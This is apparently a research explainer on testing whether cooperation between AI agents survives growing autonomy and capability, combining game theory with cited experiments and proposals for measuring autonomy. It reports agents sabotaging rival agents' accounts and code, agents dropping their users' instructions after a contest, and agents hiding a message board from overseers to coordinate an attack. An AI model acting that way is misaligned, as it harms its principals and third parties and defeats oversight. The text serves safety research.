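# Testing whether cooperation between AI agents holds as their autonomy grows

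## What does it mean for cooperation between AI agents to hold?

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as repeating a cycle of planning how to make progress, acting with the tools it has, and observing the outcome. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal.

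Agents increasingly meet other agents, some with the same principal and some with different ones. They share resources, trade, divide up work and strike agreements. A cooperative arrangement is a pattern of conduct, or an explicit agreement, that leaves every participating agent better off than if all acted alone, where "better off" means closer to the goal its principal set. Such an arrangement holds if the agents go on keeping to it when circumstances change. Two changes matter most for AI agents, because both are already under way: people give them more freedom to act, and the agents become more capable. (Words like "negotiate" and "agree" describe how agents behave. As Reid and colleagues point out, they imply nothing about human-like understanding or intent.)

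A shared computing budget is about the simplest case. Suppose an organisation gives a team of agents a fixed pool of credits for an online service, refilled once a day. Each agent finishes its own task faster by calling the service whenever that helps, and none gains by holding back alone. If all of them draw freely, the pool runs out before the refill and every task stalls, including those of agents that used very little. Cooperating means each agent keeps to a share. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, describe a harder version, in which many AI assistants work for different users and share one service that slows down for everybody when too many call it. The assistants are anonymous, have no channel for agreeing on rules, and make decisions too fast for users to approve. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports an experiment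 with the same structure. Four agents had surplus electricity by day and needed it at night, and they overdrew a common reserve that their own later supply depended on.

The other case is a truce between agents working on the same code. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same model were each told to translate one program into a different programming language, and started with no information about the others. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as a rival's. In some runs, though, the agents worked out that their orders conflicted, cleaned up the damage, agreed to stop and asked for a human to decide. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, 98% of runs ended in a truce of some kind. Most runs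 with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

### Why defection pays in a single round

In both cases an agent can do better by breaking the arrangement while the others keep to it. The agent that ignores its share of the credits finishes first. The agent that agrees to a truce and then quietly completes its own translation while the other two stand idle gets the whole program. Breaking the arrangement for one's own benefit is called defection. A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate.

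The standard model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a version about barter that suits agents better than the usual story of two arrested robbers. Suppose agents A and B have each booked an hour on different computers, and each one's job would run better on the other's machine. An agent's own hour is worth 1 to it and the other's hour is worth 2. An agent cooperates by handing over its hour and defects by keeping it. The table gives A's payoff first.

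| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are conventionally called the temptation (T = 3) for defecting against a cooperator, the reward (R = 2) for mutual cooperation, the punishment (P = 1) for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff (S = 0) for cooperating with a defector. Any numbers in the order T > R > P > S produce the dilemma.

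If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns A one point more either way, so A does not need to predict what B will do. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing only its own. If the agents took turns exploiting each other, each would alternate between 3 and 0 and average 1.5, which is still less than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

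Larger groups face much the same payoffs. In one of the games that Willis and colleagues used, each of *n* agents either keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among everyone. Each agent gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A lone defector gets 3 − 2/*n*, and a lone contributor gets 2/*n*. With four agents, those payoffs are 2.5 and 0.5. With 256, the largest group they tested, they are about 2.99 and 0.01, almost exactly as in the prisoner's dilemma.

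All of this concerns a single round. Agents that expect to meet again can base their next move on what happened in the last round, and under some conditions this makes it worthwhile to keep cooperating.

### Terms that are easily confused

Autonomy is how much an agent may do, and for how long, without a human deciding or approving. Capability is what the agent is able to do when it tries. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set autonomy separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. Their definition of autonomy is slightly narrower because it excludes the range of tools an agent can use, which they call agency. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same idea to company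 policy, where a capability assessment informs but does not settle how much autonomy a firm allows an agent.

In practice, autonomy and capability tend to rise together, because people hand longer tasks to better agents. They are also hard to measure separately, since most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks. This makes tests of cooperation hard to interpret. If last year's supervised agents kept a truce and this year's unsupervised agents break it, the cause could be the missing supervisor or the stronger model, and the comparison cannot show which.

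Capability also differs from propensity, which is what an agent tends to do when it has several options. An agent may be able to deceive its partners, for example, but rarely do so. The distinction matters because agents can cooperate simply for lack of skill. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli warns that cooperation resulting from "strategic incompetence" could give false reassurance. An agent that never found a profitable way to defect leaves the same record as one that found it and didn't use it, but the two cases support quite different guesses about how a more capable successor would behave.

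Failures to cooperate are ambiguous in the same way. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put groups of five agents in charge of a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining stock doubles every month, up to that limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Most of the fifteen models tested emptied this lake, or an equivalent resource, early on. The researchers attribute this largely to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. In other cases, a model has the skill, but a tendency leads it to a bad decision. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), existing evaluation methods handle this kind of failure poorly.

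Coordination can look like cooperation from outside. A teaching example in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* has two friends who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they both go to the Bach concert, the Bach lover gets a payoff of 2 and the Stravinsky lover gets 1. At the Stravinsky concert, these payoffs are reversed, and if the friends split up, both get 0. They may find it difficult to agree on a concert, but once they have agreed on Bach, even the Stravinsky lover would drop from 1 to 0 by going elsewhere, so neither has a reason to leave. In a test that used only such problems, agents might keep to their arrangements at every level of autonomy, but the results would not show what they do when they could gain by leaving.

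Last, a high level of cooperation is different from a stable one. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, each under the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good". Both cooperate for fifty rounds. In round 51, a network fault turns A's cooperative move into a defection, so B defects from round 52 onward and A from round 53. Each finishes with 151 points, against 200 for unbroken cooperation. Anyone who stopped watching at round 50 would have reported full cooperation. If the rule instead ignored a single defection, the first fifty rounds would look the same, but the pair would return to full cooperation in round 52.

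Piatti and colleagues tried a disturbance of this kind with GPT-4o, the most successful model in their study. Four agents had three simulated months to settle into sustainable habits. Then a newcomer joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and no record of what the group had done. The share of runs in which the resource lasted the full twelve months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average total catch per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8 units. Each percentage comes from fifteen runs, so the number of runs that survived fell from eight to five, which is only suggestive. Some groups coped with the disturbance. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after discussion with the others.

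Anthropic's 98% figure needs the same caution. It is the share of four-hour runs that ended in a truce, and doesn't measure whether those truces would last a week or survive a message from one user saying that the translation is overdue.

### Whose interest a stable arrangement serves

Cooperation between agents can hold and still be bad for the people the agents work for, or for everyone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by including collusion, alongside miscoordination and conflict, in its classification of how groups of agents fail.

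Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. In one demonstration, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The two sets of rules tell drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. Although the models had the same aim throughout, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

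Conflict is the failure of agents with different goals to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is conflict in this sense, and so is an exhausted computing budget. But if A defects while B cooperates, A gets 3 and B gets 0, and any outcome better for B would be worse for A. The definition doesn't count this as conflict, even though A has broken the cooperative arrangement. An experimenter therefore has to watch for departures from the arrangement as well as for wasteful outcomes.

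Collusion is cooperation that ought not to happen, typically secret and harmful to someone else. In the textbook case, sellers' agents keep prices high, and a stable arrangement benefits their principals, the sellers, while customers pay more. In other cases the principals lose. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation set up a hidden message board and coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually re-established it. Their cooperation would therefore score well on a test that measured only recovery from a disturbance.

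Even a peaceful settlement between agents can go against a principal's interests. In several of Anthropic's codebase runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages and let the winner keep the program. The Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents conceded gracefully, and so abandoned their own users' instructions. It is hard to say whether this counts as a success, because the sabotage stopped but no human chose the outcome. The Cooperative AI Foundation observes that most people and companies would probably prefer an assistant that protects their interests to one that always puts the common good first. A test that finds an arrangement stable should therefore also establish who gains from it.

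### The question, stated exactly

For a given arrangement, how does the chance of breakdown change as the agents' autonomy and capability rise?

"Given" means that the number of agents, the payoffs, the rules and any disturbances stay the same while autonomy and capability vary. Researchers need to define "breakdown" before the experiment starts. For the computing budget, it might be any day the pool runs out before the refill, and for the truce, the first time an agent blocks or overwrites another's work after agreeing to stop. The question is about a chance because identical set-ups end differently. Anthropic, for example, ran 120 episodes with each model and saw several kinds of ending. Researchers also need to specify the period the chance covers, since an arrangement with a small risk of failure each day will probably fail if it runs for long enough.

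Autonomy and capability may also have a larger effect together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an arrangement breaks down in 5% of runs with weak, closely supervised agents. Removing the supervision raises this to 6%, because weak agents rarely find a way to gain by breaking it. Using strong agents but keeping the supervision raises it to 7%, because the supervisor catches most breaches. Doing both could still raise it to 30%, and experiments that changed only one factor at a time would miss this.

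We also can't safely assume the direction of the effect. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But they think conflict and collusion may get worse, because skill doesn't remove the tension between the agents' goals and the outcome people want. In the codebase experiment, truces were far more common with Mythos 5 than with the oldest models, but models of its class often locked the other agents out before making peace. Anthropic concluded that the disposition to get along with other agents varies independently of other capabilities.

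## What keeps agents cooperating, and what could greater autonomy change?

Agents that expect to meet again risk losing each other's future cooperation if they defect. Game theorists can calculate when that loss outweighs the gain from defecting. The calculation separates the ways in which greater autonomy could weaken or strengthen cooperation.

### When future cooperation is worth more than one defection

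Suppose A and B play the computer-swapping game above repeatedly. After each round, they play another with a fixed probability δ (delta), called the continuation probability. With δ = 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average. Both agents follow the unforgiving rule from the hundred-round example, under which one defection ends cooperation for good. Game theorists call this rule "grim". *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of experiments with people, uses grim to find the lowest δ at which mutual cooperation can last, because no punishment is harsher.

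If A always cooperates, it gets R in every round. The second round happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so A's expected total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If A defects in the first round, it gets T once. B then defects for good, A's best reply is to do the same, and A gets P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

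R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Moving the terms with δ to one side gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 3, R = 2 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5. At δ = 0.8, A expects 10 points from cooperating and 7 from defecting. At δ = 0.4, it expects about 3.3 from cooperating and 3.7 from defecting, so defecting is better for it. Waiting until a later round to defect doesn't change which choice is better, because the expected future is the same from every round.

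### Defections that go unnoticed

So far we have assumed that B sees every defection. In practice, an agent may overdraw a shared computing budget undetected, since the service could be slow for many other reasons. Suppose a log flags each defection with probability *q*, and both agents see the flag. Without a flag, B suspects nothing and keeps cooperating.

By defecting once, A gains T − R immediately. If the log misses it, nothing else changes. If the log flags it, A gets P instead of R in every later round, which costs it R − P each time. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + … = δ/(1 − δ), so A's expected loss is *q*δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays if this loss is at least as large as the gain:

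*q*δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R,

which rearranges to

*q* ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

At δ = 0.8, A expects four more rounds and would lose one point in each, against a gain of one point now. It should therefore cooperate if the log catches at least one defection in four. If T rises from 3 to 3.5, the gain becomes 1.5 and the threshold rises to 0.375. A log that catches 30% of defections would be good enough in the first case and too weak in the second, although nothing about the log has changed. (Setting *q* to 1 gives back the earlier condition. An agent that plans to defect in every round until the log catches it faces the same threshold.)

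False alarms make cooperation harder to sustain. If the log also wrongly flags A in one out of ten honest rounds, and never wrongly flags B, the threshold at δ = 0.8 rises from 0.25 to 0.45. A has less to lose by defecting because it may lose B's cooperation even if it stays honest. But B can't ignore doubtful flags. As Dal Bó and Fréchette explain, agents with imperfect information must sometimes punish even when they understand that nobody cheated, or the incentive to cooperate disappears. Dal Bó and Fréchette also review experiments with people. In one, cooperation and earnings fell as the information got noisier, but two others found no loss of earnings compared with perfect information.

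### Six things autonomy could change

Autonomy can affect every term in the formula, although it isn't a term itself. It can weaken cooperation through some terms and strengthen it through others, so "more autonomy weakens cooperation" has to be tested as several hypotheses. The examples below start from δ = 0.8 and the usual payoffs, where cooperation requires a detection rate of at least 0.25.

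| What greater autonomy may bring | Change in the calculation | Example | Pushes towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gains from defection | T rises | T from 3 to 3.5: required detection rate rises to 0.375 | Breakdown |
| Better concealment | *q* falls | *q* from 0.4 to 0.2: now below the required 0.25 | Breakdown |
| Better detection by partners | *q* rises | *q* from 0.2 to 0.4: now above the required 0.25 | Cooperation |
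| Better options outside the arrangement | P rises | P from 1 to 1.5: required detection rate rises to 0.5 | Breakdown |
| A shorter horizon | δ falls | δ from 0.8 to 0.6: required detection rate rises to 0.67 | Breakdown |
| Binding commitments | T falls | Penalty of 0.5 for defecting: required detection rate falls to 0.125 | Cooperation |

The gain from a single defection grows when, for instance, an agent gets the authority to spend money or delete files. P is the agent's payoff after cooperation ends, so an agent that may rent its own computing or recruit other helpers has a higher P and loses less from B's punishment. If only A has such an option, only A's threshold rises, but one defector is enough to end the arrangement. A test that averages the incentives of all agents could miss this. Autonomy could also make cooperation more productive, for example by letting agents divide work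 more sensibly, which would raise R and favour stability.

Concealment and detection are hard to separate because the same permission often helps with both. An agent with access to the logs can alter the record of what it did, but partners with the same access can use it to catch the agent. Which effect is larger seems to me an open question, so an experiment would have to measure *q* rather than assume it.

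Partners can also pool what they know. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) analyses a game in which an agent that receives or is refused a favour tells the whole community what happened. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium provided that agents act on the reports, even though most of them saw nothing themselves. Truthful reports work as well as direct observation, but an agent that is free to send messages can also send false ones.

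Agents that may choose their own partners can leave sooner, which shortens the horizon and lowers δ, though longer unsupervised tasks could raise it. Agents may also learn exactly when the interaction will end, a case the formula doesn't cover because it assumes a constant δ. In a ten-round game, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so a self-interested agent defects. Both agents can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine won't be rewarded in round ten, and they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so they defect from round one.

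Language models follow this logic unevenly. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told 25 models that their games would last ten rounds. GPT-5 Nano defected almost throughout. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with roughly 10 to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that some models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. The difference matters for a test of stability because, if the second explanation is right, a more capable successor might start applying backward induction and stop cooperating.

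The prospect of a game ending does not affect all AI agents in the same way. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but neither it nor any smaller model reasoned backwards from the last round. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), by contrast, agents gradually became less generous as the end approached. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), when the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 10% to 75%, a Gemini model began defecting constantly, while an OpenAI model never defected first.

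None of this applies unless the agents also know that the number of rounds is limited. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper, which described the upper limit on rounds as known even though nobody had told the models about it. Their cooperation rates of 89 to 95% through round 15 were therefore consistent with the theory, which allows cooperation when the end is unknown.

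Unlike the other five changes, binding commitments can remove the dilemma altogether. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) studies contracts under which agents pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose A and B sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the other agent 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 1.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from defecting back. Each agent therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other does, even in a single round. Another device is a mediator, a third party that moves for any agent that delegates to it. If the mediator announces that it will cooperate when both agents delegate and defect when only one does, neither gains by staying out. Both devices need someone to enforce them, and an agent with enough freedom to sign a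 contract may also be able to evade it.

### Promises from a partner that is growing stronger

The calculations above compare fixed levels of autonomy. Moving from one level to another can itself cause problems, and the best-developed explanation comes from the study of war.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why states fight when fighting is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. One answer is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer the settlement to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can enforce it. A state that expects to grow stronger can promise restraint, but once it is stronger it will demand more. Its rival knows this and may attack while it still has the advantage. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other's motives or strength. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms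 it would have to accept later, not a later attack.

For example, suppose two agents, A and B, divide one unit of computing time a day. Either can try to shut the other out permanently and take all the computing time, but the struggle would destroy 20% of it for good. A would have a 30% chance of winning today, but an upgrade will raise that to 70% tomorrow.

- If B fights today, it expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 units a day.
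- If B waits, the upgraded A can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting and will accept no less, which leaves B at most 0.44.

B fights today because the most A can offer is the whole of today's unit, which is little compared with what is at stake over a long relationship. A permanent split of 0.65 for B and 0.35 for A would be better for both than fighting today, since A expects only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from a fight. But A would have no reason to respect that split tomorrow.

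Whether B fights depends on how much the upgrade strengthens A. If it raised A's chance to only 50%, B could keep 0.6 by waiting and would stay peaceful. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the surplus that peace preserves. If fighting destroys a share *d* of what is at stake and the parties are very patient, they fight when the shift exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*), here 25 percentage points. Many small upgrades may therefore be safer than one large one. The agent that isn't getting the upgrade can also start the fight before the upgrade happens, so an experimenter who watches only the upgraded agent afterwards would miss how cooperation broke down.

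Powell's argument applies to AI agents only if four conditions hold: the parties cannot commit to future divisions, each can use force to secure a share, force destroys some of the value, and relative power shifts. States meet the first condition because no authority stands above them, but agents often have a platform operator, a shared principal or a court that can hold their principals to a contract. The second condition fits the translation agents that disabled each other's accounts, but not the computing budget, where overdrawing today doesn't secure a share of the budget after tomorrow's refill. Even a lockout may be temporary if an administrator can restore access. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem even for states. Their objection is stronger for agents when a human can reverse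 the outcome of a fight.

Relative power may not shift if a developer upgrades every agent at once. It is also unclear whose future is at stake. A state expects to exist next year, but an agent may not remember earlier rounds, know about a planned upgrade or have a goal that extends to its successor. Its principal usually does have a lasting interest, so the analogy fits best when competing firms give their agents long-term objectives and tell them about upcoming upgrades. Fearon describes a remedy for states in which the rising party gives up or shares some of its new strength. Developers could copy this fairly easily by upgrading both agents or withholding some permissions.

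Another of Fearon's examples shows a limit of the formulas above. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game can't help them, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Similarly, if an agent's first defection can permanently remove its partner's access, the threat of future punishment can't deter the agent, however high δ is.

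### Why agents may miss an arrangement that would work

Meeting the condition for cooperation shows only that cooperation can be an equilibrium. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by cooperating alone, just as in a single round. When agents are patient enough, there are many more equilibria between these extremes, a result game theorists call the folk theorem.

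Which equilibrium the agents reach depends partly on what they expect of each other. Suppose A thinks that B plays grim with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. At δ = 0.8, A expects 4 + 6*p* points from playing grim and 5 + 2*p* from always defecting, so it should try cooperating if *p* is at least 0.25. This matches the detection threshold only because of the payoffs chosen here. At δ = 0.6, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but *p* must be at least 2/3 for A to try it. The payoff S, which was not in the earlier formulas, matters now because A risks receiving it in the first round.

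People often fail to reach the better equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants. By the seventh repeated game, first-round cooperation was 49% where cooperation could be an equilibrium and 14% where it could not. Among the set-ups where it could, the rate ranged from 0 to 87%. People also responded more to incentives with practice. For one set of payoffs, the survey's estimates imply that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 adds 13 percentage points to first-round cooperation in people's first game and 61 points in their fifteenth. An agent that starts every test with an empty memory gets no such practice, so a weak response to incentives in one game may reflect inexperience.

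Models can miss the better equilibrium even with help. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) had copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play a prisoner's dilemma for at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of continuing after each round from then on. With the payoffs used, the threat of permanent punishment for defecting would support cooperation at any discount factor (δ) above 0.4. The instructions described a cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it. Kang compared three ways of choosing a move: the model chose directly with reasoning switched off, predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it, or inferred the opponent's strategy and simulated how different plans would turn out.

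In rounds 190 to 200, all three methods always produced moves consistent with some equilibrium. Counting any settled pattern as stable would therefore have given mutual defection a perfect score. Only the planning method produced the cooperative equilibrium, in 99.5% of cases, or 72.7% when the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy experience. The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the ability to plan ahead.

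In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde distinguishes three ways a model can fail to cooperate. It may not recognise a cooperative equilibrium, may not select it, or may not carry it out correctly. Greater autonomy could affect any of these without changing the payoffs. For example, agents that stop trusting each other after a change in permissions may start defecting even though cooperation would still benefit them. To distinguish this from a real change in incentives, an experimenter has to know what the agents expected of each other as well as what they stood to gain.

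## How can autonomy be varied without changing everything else?

A company that gives its agents "more autonomy" usually changes several things at once. It stops requiring approvals, lets the agents run overnight, and adds tools so that they don't get stuck. If the agents then stop cooperating over a shared budget, nobody can tell which change was responsible. An experimenter can avoid this by treating autonomy as a set of separate variables that can be changed independently.

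*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) does something similar for software teams. Its five levels combine four separate authorities: carrying out tasks, dividing them up, starting them, and changing the terms of the collaboration. Tests of cooperation need a somewhat different list because they must also cover what agents do with each other. The levels below are a proposal, not an established standard, though the row on tools is partly based on a scale in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025).

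| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Every action that changes anything | Only spending, deleting and changing access | None |
| Unsupervised work | One action, then a check-in | Fifty actions, then a check-in | The whole task |
| Tools and permissions | Messages and the one action the arrangement concerns | A fixed list of tools | Any code, with write access to shared systems |
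| Memory between sessions | None | A factual summary from the experimenter | Notes the agent writes and edits itself |
| Communication between agents | Public messages only | Private messages that principals can read | Private messages that only the researchers can read |
| Commitments | The experimenter sets the terms | Agents propose terms and principals approve them | Agents make, revise and leave agreements themselves |

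Even agents at the high level should run inside a sealed test network. Feng and colleagues would count the tools row as agency rather than autonomy, so it helps to report it separately.

The approval setting does little to limit an agent's autonomy unless the approver reviews the requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Most of those actions may well have been harmless, but Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. An agent's software can also let it proceed without approval. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, has a setting that makes an agent always ask for human input, but Cihon and colleagues point out that the agent may still continue after a delay if the developer has also given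 it an automatic reply.

The simplest solution is a scripted approver, or a separate model with fixed written rules, that works the same way in every run. The experimenter can insert some requests that would break the arrangement and count the refusals. If the approver refuses only two out of ten, the agents have much more freedom than the table indicates.

Most of these controls also have side effects. An agent that waits for approval reaches a shared resource later than one that doesn't, which changes its payoffs. The simulated clock should therefore stop while the agent waits. Memory gives a model more text to read, and the extra length alone could affect its behaviour, so agents in the no-memory condition could get equally long notes about something irrelevant. Access to the logs can help agents both hide and catch defections, so some runs should give access only to one agent, and other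 runs only to its partners.

### Measuring how much autonomy agents have

Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs the agent, which helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and work with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or before it does something consequential. An observer can only watch or press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same levels to help grade the risks of agents that companies build for themselves.

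This scale is too coarse for an experiment, though it works well for describing a product. Moving from consultant to approver simultaneously changes whether the user can revise the agent's plan, how often the user gives feedback, and which decisions need a human. The scale also describes an agent's dealings with its user, so two agents could both be at the top level with or without a private channel between them.

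Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent attempts a set of tasks alone, and the user then gets more involved in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. But if the developer swaps in a stronger model and changes nothing else, the agent will probably need less help and so get a higher level, which means the measure still depends on capability. *Defining AI Agents* lists scales that define autonomy by task performance, and these have the same problem. An experimenter should fix the level by rule, then record how much help the agents used.

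Cihon and colleagues score the code that runs an agent, without running the agent itself. They score five attributes: the actions the agent can take, its environment, how freely agents interact, how often they consult a human, and how easily people can see what the system is doing. Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications this way. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools. An experimenter who writes the code has less trouble scoring actions, and could publish the scores as a description of each condition. The scores would not show how often an agent stops to ask when it already has permission to continue.

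Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code to measure the length of a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. People also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. So approving actions and watching for trouble are different forms of supervision, and an experiment could include a condition where the agent needs no approval but a supervisor can step in.

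Turn length grew smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. That seems reasonable, but the data can't separate the causes, because faster models shorten turns, harder tasks lengthen them, and the mix of users kept changing. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The approval figures also come from an older version of the product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that automated classifiers will do much of the approving by default on several subscription plans.

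### Why a time horizon is not a measure of autonomy

The best-known number in this area is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon by task difficulty and says that it is not the time an agent can work alone. METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to attempt them. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

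In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as

*h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is 12 × 1/4 = 3 hours.

An agent could have a five-hour time horizon and still need permission for every command. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person five hours usually takes an agent much less time. Anthropic sets METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 beside Claude Code's longest turns of about 42 minutes, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable.

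The strongest current models are too capable for this measure to be reliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. The next month, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that measuring these capabilities was getting harder. A single figure for the strongest current models would therefore be misleading, although it is safe to say that they are well beyond Opus 4.6.

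Time horizon estimates for weaker models are usable but need careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models with evenly spaced horizons may therefore be unevenly spaced in capability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the error would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

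How well such benchmarks predict real work is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a projected 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal work. The larger figure is extrapolated from another capability index, not measured by METR, so the size of the gap is uncertain. METR's tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so models with longer horizons may not be better at bargaining or at spotting a profitable breach. I would use the horizon to choose a wide range of models, then measure the relevant skills in the test setting.

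### Crossing autonomy with capability

Two comparisons can separate the causes. The first tests a single model at several autonomy levels. Since the model stays the same, a difference in breakdowns must come from the settings or from chance. But the result applies only to that model, and a stronger one might use the same freedom differently.

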